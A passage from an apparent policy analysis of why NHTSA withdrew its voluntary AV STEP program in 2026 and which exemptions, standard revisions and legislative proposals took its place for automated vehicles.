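A voluntary program collects data only from companies that join, and a company joins only if it expects the benefits to outweigh the burdens. Companies with compliant vehicles had little to gain from joining, and it would have subjected them to new restrictions, including the one on passengers.

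Earlier voluntary efforts gave some reason to doubt that many companies would join AV STEP. When the department issued its AV 3.0 policy in 2018, the National Safety Council pointed out that dozens of companies were testing vehicles but only four had submitted voluntary safety assessments. By mid-2025, 39 companies and organizations had given data to AV TEST, a voluntary federal program for tracking deployments, while 114 companies had to report crashes under the Standing General Order, according to ITS America (2025). These numbers are suggestive at best, because the order also covers makers of driver assistance systems and neither voluntary effort offered the exemptions proposed in AV STEP. But NHTSA also forecast modest participation.

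The industry proposed lowering the burdens. For companies that needed no exemption, the Alliance favored something like the lighter alternative that NHTSA had described but set aside. That would probably have attracted more of these companies but deprived NHTSA of the information that made the program worth running.

It is also unclear whether reporting was the main obstacle to joining. On NHTSA's figures, a company running a compliant fleet in two cities, with no usable assessment, would take almost four years to spend as much on reporting as it had on applying. The Alliance offered no cost estimates of its own and did not say how many companies would join if NHTSA made the changes it requested.

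The National Safety Council drew the opposite conclusion. Crowell & Moring quote it as saying that the program should go from "voluntary to mandatory". A mandatory program solves the participation problem completely, and it reaches careless companies, which have the most reason to stay out of a voluntary one however small the burden. But a binding standard requires methods of measurement, which NHTSA had conceded it did not yet have. The Transportation Trades Department took this admission as proof that mandatory standards were urgently needed, but it is better evidence for keeping the vehicles off the road until someone develops the methods. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, came closer to that view in December 2024, when she told Schwab that expanding deployment "seems premature".

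Waiting would also have meant more crashes if automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, and NHTSA's existing rules would have let compliant vehicles keep operating anyway. In its House statement, the safety council did not estimate how many crashes a mandatory standard would prevent or explain what test it should contain.

NHTSA can require reporting much more easily than it can set a mandatory performance standard, as its Standing General Order shows. It could have required basic operating data from every company and limited the outside assessment to those that wanted exemptions. Neither the Alliance in its comment nor the council in its statement to the House proposed that combination.

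## Why NHTSA withdrew the proposal and what replaced it

NHTSA withdrew AV STEP 15 months after the comment period closed. Within the first three months of that period's close, it had already announced most of the measures it later described as better ways to reach the same goals.

### The measures of spring 2025

The Department of Transportation and NHTSA announced an Automated Vehicle Framework on April 24, 2025, 38 days after the comment deadline. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists the framework's three principles: keeping vehicles already on the road safe, removing unnecessary regulatory barriers, and enabling commercial deployment. Duffy said the framework would move the country "closer to a single national standard", according to Transportation Today's *NHTSA unveils automated vehicle framework*.

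On the same day, NHTSA opened the section 30114(a) exemptions, until then available only for imports, to vehicles built in the United States. AV STEP would have made this change by regulation, but NHTSA's chief counsel announced it in an open letter. The agency said the old restriction had unintentionally favored companies that build vehicles abroad. Its Automated Vehicle Exemption Program, which handles these requests, issued exemptions for more than 460 imported vehicles from 2016 through 2025. In August 2025, NHTSA announced the first demonstration exemption for American-built automated vehicles.

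However, the wider program did not include AV STEP's most valuable offer, which would have let some participants charge fares. NHTSA designed the wider program for vehicles "not engaged in commercial deployments".

NHTSA also reduced the reporting requirements in the Standing General Order, effective June 16. Companies no longer have to report some kinds of crashes that had seldom led to follow-up, submit duplicate reports of a crash that another company has reported, or file monthly reports when they have nothing to report. According to NHTSA, most crashes that were reportable before the change still are.

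On June 13, 2025, NHTSA announced a faster process for the general exemptions under section 30113, which allow sale and commercial service. The agency had previously set any terms once, for the life of the vehicle. That worked badly for automated driving, because a company might start with a few slow vehicles in one district and want to run a citywide service a year later. NHTSA now attaches a permanent condition that keeps the vehicles under oversight, and puts the detailed terms in a separate "operational authorization" that it can revise. AV STEP's participation letters would have worked much the same way.

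### NHTSA's reasons

NHTSA announced the withdrawal on June 25, 2026, and the notice appeared in the Federal Register the next day. In its summary, NHTSA attributed the decision to its reevaluation, the comments and "subsequent progress on other ADS initiatives". Crowell & Moring explain the reasoning more fully, although their alert misdates the original proposal to 2026.

NHTSA withdrew the proposal mainly because it expected few companies to join. It had wanted AV STEP to bring "a substantial volume of ADS operations" under its oversight, but concluded from the industry's comments that participation would be "minimal". As evidence, it quoted the Alliance's warning that the reporting burdens would probably outweigh the benefits, and a harsher assessment from ACES. Crowell & Moring's account names only one other commenter, the National Safety Council, and does not mention AVIA.

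Those comments are evidence that the program was unattractive as drafted. But NHTSA had forecast an average of only 17 participants, and if the largest fleets had been among them, those few companies could have accounted for most of the country's driverless miles. Low interest was also a reason to revise the proposal, for example by cutting the reports that companies found most burdensome.

NHTSA's 2025 measures had weakened the case for joining AV STEP. A company with an unconventional American-built vehicle could now seek a research exemption through the existing program, or a commercial one through a faster version of the existing process. These changes helped make the prediction of "sparse participation" more believable in June 2026 than when comments closed.

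The agency also pointed to disagreement over federal and state roles. Some in the industry wanted a uniform federal program, while other commenters preferred state-by-state oversight. This disagreement alone is a weak reason for withdrawal, because AV STEP would not have changed state powers, and neither do the measures that replaced it. It better explains why companies that wanted uniform rules would stay out of the program.

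The department evidently did not object to voluntary programs as such. In a letter on July 22, less than four weeks after the withdrawal, Duffy asked Congress to "establish a voluntary AV pilot program with preemptive authority", meaning the power to override state law. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, quotes the letter.

NHTSA's third concern was the independent assessment, which it called an "essential element" of AV STEP. The Alliance and the unions had both criticized it, for opposite reasons. An accreditation system might have satisfied the unions, but it would have done little for a company that didn't want any outside assessor.

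Finally, NHTSA argued that it was already achieving AV STEP's goals by other means, citing the wider exemption program, the faster general exemptions and the trimmed crash reporting. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), a law firm newsletter, says the agency considered its newer initiatives a better way to advance its objectives. NHTSA's argument is largely true of exemptions, but much less so of safety evaluation and public data.

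The change of administration also contributed to the reevaluation. The new administration was unlikely to be strongly committed to AV STEP. *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, a September 2026 press release from the U.S. Department of Transportation, criticizes "years of AV policy inaction" under the previous administration.

### Exemptions after AV STEP

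On July 30, 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary and AVIA member, the agency's first exemption for paid service in robotaxis built without steering wheels or pedals. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Smart Cities Dive reported that Zoox was still working with regulators in Nevada and California to meet their requirements for paid rides.

The exemption covers parts of eight safety standards, including those on windshield wipers, rear visibility, brakes, window glass and occupant protection. NHTSA (2026) relied on one of the statutory tests that AV STEP would have set aside. It found that compliance would keep Zoox from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard.

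That finding mostly concerns the vehicle, and NHTSA will assess the driving through continuing oversight. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, said Zoox's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements for a compliant vehicle, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the ADS would "operate appropriately". Zoox must therefore file extra reports on matters including crashes and inappropriate stops (Carrier Management, 2026). It must also keep its remote operators in the United States, and it cannot sell the vehicles to the public. NHTSA can change the conditions as it monitors the vehicles, or revoke the exemption if serious safety problems emerge. The exemption therefore subjects Zoox to much of the supervision that AV STEP proposed.

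The general route is also fairly open to the public. Section 30113 requires NHTSA to announce each application, take comments and publish its decision. Zoox's public docket includes its emergency response guide and first-responder training material. City officials can comment too, though NACTO had wanted them to have a formal role in the review.

NHTSA published interim guidance for future applicants at the same time. It blamed earlier delays partly on long rounds of follow-up questions, so the guidance describes the information the agency finds useful and includes a section on automated vehicles. Comments were due on August 31, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to September 30 at the Alliance's request. A separate interim rule allows an exemption to cover vehicles that a company built before it took effect, which helps developers that already have a fleet waiting. Applications for Robomart's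 small delivery vehicle and for a driverless transit shuttle were pending that summer.

The hypothetical company with 200 American-built robotaxis that have no steering wheel no longer needs to commission an $800,000 assessment or explain how a taxi service counts as research. But it has to satisfy one of the statutory tests and wait for public comment, and it can add no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. That limit doesn't affect a fleet of 200, but AV STEP might have been much better for a company that hopes to run tens of thousands of robotaxis.

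### Standards written for human drivers

Changing the standards would make many exemptions unnecessary. In March and April 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirements for a gear position display and for windshield clearing and wiping systems in vehicles with no manual controls. It also addressed a rule that requires a tire information label on the "driver's side," which these vehicles may not have.

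The brake proposal, published the same day as the withdrawal notice, is more substantial. Crowell & Moring explain that NHTSA would require a brake pedal only in vehicles with manual driving controls and let an onboard system operate the brakes in the others. Every vehicle would still have to stop within the same distance, but for an automated vehicle that distance would be measured from when the electronic command is sent rather than when a driver presses the pedal. Transport Topics named Waymo and Tesla among the companies that could benefit.

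Zoox's exemption, which involves eight standards, gives a rough measure of how much of this work remains. By the end of July, NHTSA had published proposals on three of them. In September, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) listed another four among the proposed or ongoing updates, but not the eighth, which covers window glass. The changes may also leave in place some of the provisions that Zoox's vehicle fails.

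Zoox accepted extra reporting and continuing oversight because it needed an exemption. Once the standards accommodate a robotaxi without manual controls, its manufacturer can certify it and put it on the road without seeking NHTSA's approval. Each update is sensible in itself, since a computer that doesn't look through the windshield doesn't need wipers. But together the updates will remove NHTSA's main opportunity to impose conditions on a new service, unless the agency first finishes a standard for how the vehicle drives.

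### Evaluating how the system drives

NHTSA said on March 10, 2026 that it had begun work on such a standard. It held a public meeting the same day, at which Morrison spoke with the chief executives of Aurora, Waymo and Zoox, all AVIA members. The federal regulatory agenda describes a plan to identify the driving competencies a system needs and to test them in ways that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". NHTSA also intends to develop measures that predict and track safety outcomes. A three-year, $5 million partnership with a consortium linked to SAE, the engineering standards body, will support the work.

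If the new plan succeeds, it will improve on AV STEP in one important respect, because a binding standard would apply to every manufacturer, not just volunteers. But in September NHTSA was still preparing an advance notice, which asks for comments before the agency proposes any rule. The law also requires safety standards to be objective and practicable. The plan doesn't by itself supply the data and methods that NHTSA found lacking in 2025, and the agency gave up one source of that data when it withdrew AV STEP.

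An international agreement may eventually bring back safety cases. On June 24, two days before the withdrawal notice appeared, the United States voted for a United Nations regulation on automated driving. The draft that NHTSA had put out for comment required manufacturers to submit a valid safety case, run a safety management system and monitor vehicles after deployment. The regulation will bind manufacturers in the United States only if NHTSA adopts its requirements through its own rule.

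The department's national strategy, *America Leads*, followed on September 3. It covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030 and replaces a series of policy statements that began in 2016. Fischer stresses that the strategy creates no binding obligations, and it leaves the division of authority between NHTSA and the states unchanged. But it notes that a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may be evidence of a safety defect, which would let NHTSA act on a matter normally left to local police. NHTSA is also preparing voluntary guidance on remote operations, software updates, emergency responders and safety management to replace a 2017 document.

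Without a standard in place, NHTSA still mostly finds problems after they occur. On July 8, 2026, it told developers in a letter that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to recognize flares or traffic cones. NHTSA asked companies to bring solutions to meetings with the agency and threatened enforcement against any that failed to act, but it set no performance standard. AV STEP would have required applicants to explain in advance how their vehicles would deal with emergency workers. That might have exposed some of these failures earlier, though only at companies that chose to apply.

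### What nothing has replaced

No measure in NHTSA's July 2026 summary of its work requires an independent assessment. NHTSA staff examine a company's evidence when it applies for an exemption, but a company with compliant vehicles doesn't need an exemption. The hypothetical operator of 200 driverless SUVs can therefore expand without anyone outside the company reviewing its safety case, unless a state requires a review or NHTSA opens an investigation. AV STEP would have given that operator a reason to accept a review, though it would not have required one.

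Nothing has replaced the operating data that AV STEP would have published, either. NHTSA still posts crash reports, and its work with companies on those reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls from June 2025 to July 2026. But the reports leave out much of that operating data, such as how many vehicles a company runs in each zip code and how often staff have to rescue one.

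From mid-June to the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without the miles driven over the same period. AV STEP would have given NHTSA that mileage, though only for the program's participants.

A smaller casualty is the proposed exemption procedure for retrofits. Neither NHTSA's summary nor Fischer's list of pending rules includes a replacement.

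### AVIA's requests and Congress

In most respects, the new measures suit AVIA better than AV STEP did. They put changes to the standards first and don't require an outside assessor. But most of what AVIA wanted was still unfinished when the strategy appeared.

| AVIA's request | Where it stood in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Standards that do not assume a human driver | NHTSA had proposed several changes and was working on more |
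| Federal tests of driving competency, which AVIA itself had softened by 2026 | NHTSA was preparing an advance notice |
| A compulsory safety case | Not on Fischer's list of pending rules |
| Less burdensome crash reporting | Partly met by the trimmed order, which NHTSA planned to turn into a regulation |
| Trucks with no human on board | The federal trucking regulator was drafting rule changes |
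| A national safety data repository | Duffy had asked Congress for "national data-sharing initiatives" |
| A voluntary program with uniform federal rules | Duffy had asked Congress for a pilot program that could override state law |
| Paid service under the 2015 testing exception | Congress would have to amend the exception |
| A declaration that making manual controls inaccessible is legal | AVIA had asked Congress for this |

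Only Congress can lift the statutory ceiling of 2,500 vehicles, and Duffy asked it to do so in his July letter. AVIA (2023) had urged lawmakers to reform the exemption process three years earlier, but Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters that attempts to pass a law making it easier to deploy robotaxis without human controls had been failing for years.

The best opportunity in 2026 was the renewal of the surface transportation funding law, which was due to expire on September 30. By the end of July, the House transportation committee had advanced its version, the BUILD America 250 Act, which included what lawmakers called the first federal framework for autonomous commercial vehicles. The bill would help AVIA's truck developers more than its robotaxi companies, because it did not include the SELF DRIVE Act.

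Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, meanwhile introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would require operators to staff an emergency hotline around the clock and answer within 30 seconds. Authorities could order vehicles to stay out of an area for up to 72 hours, and operators would have two minutes to comply. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum performance standards for how vehicles support first responders. San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief backed the bill. Like the SELF DRIVE Act, it will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.
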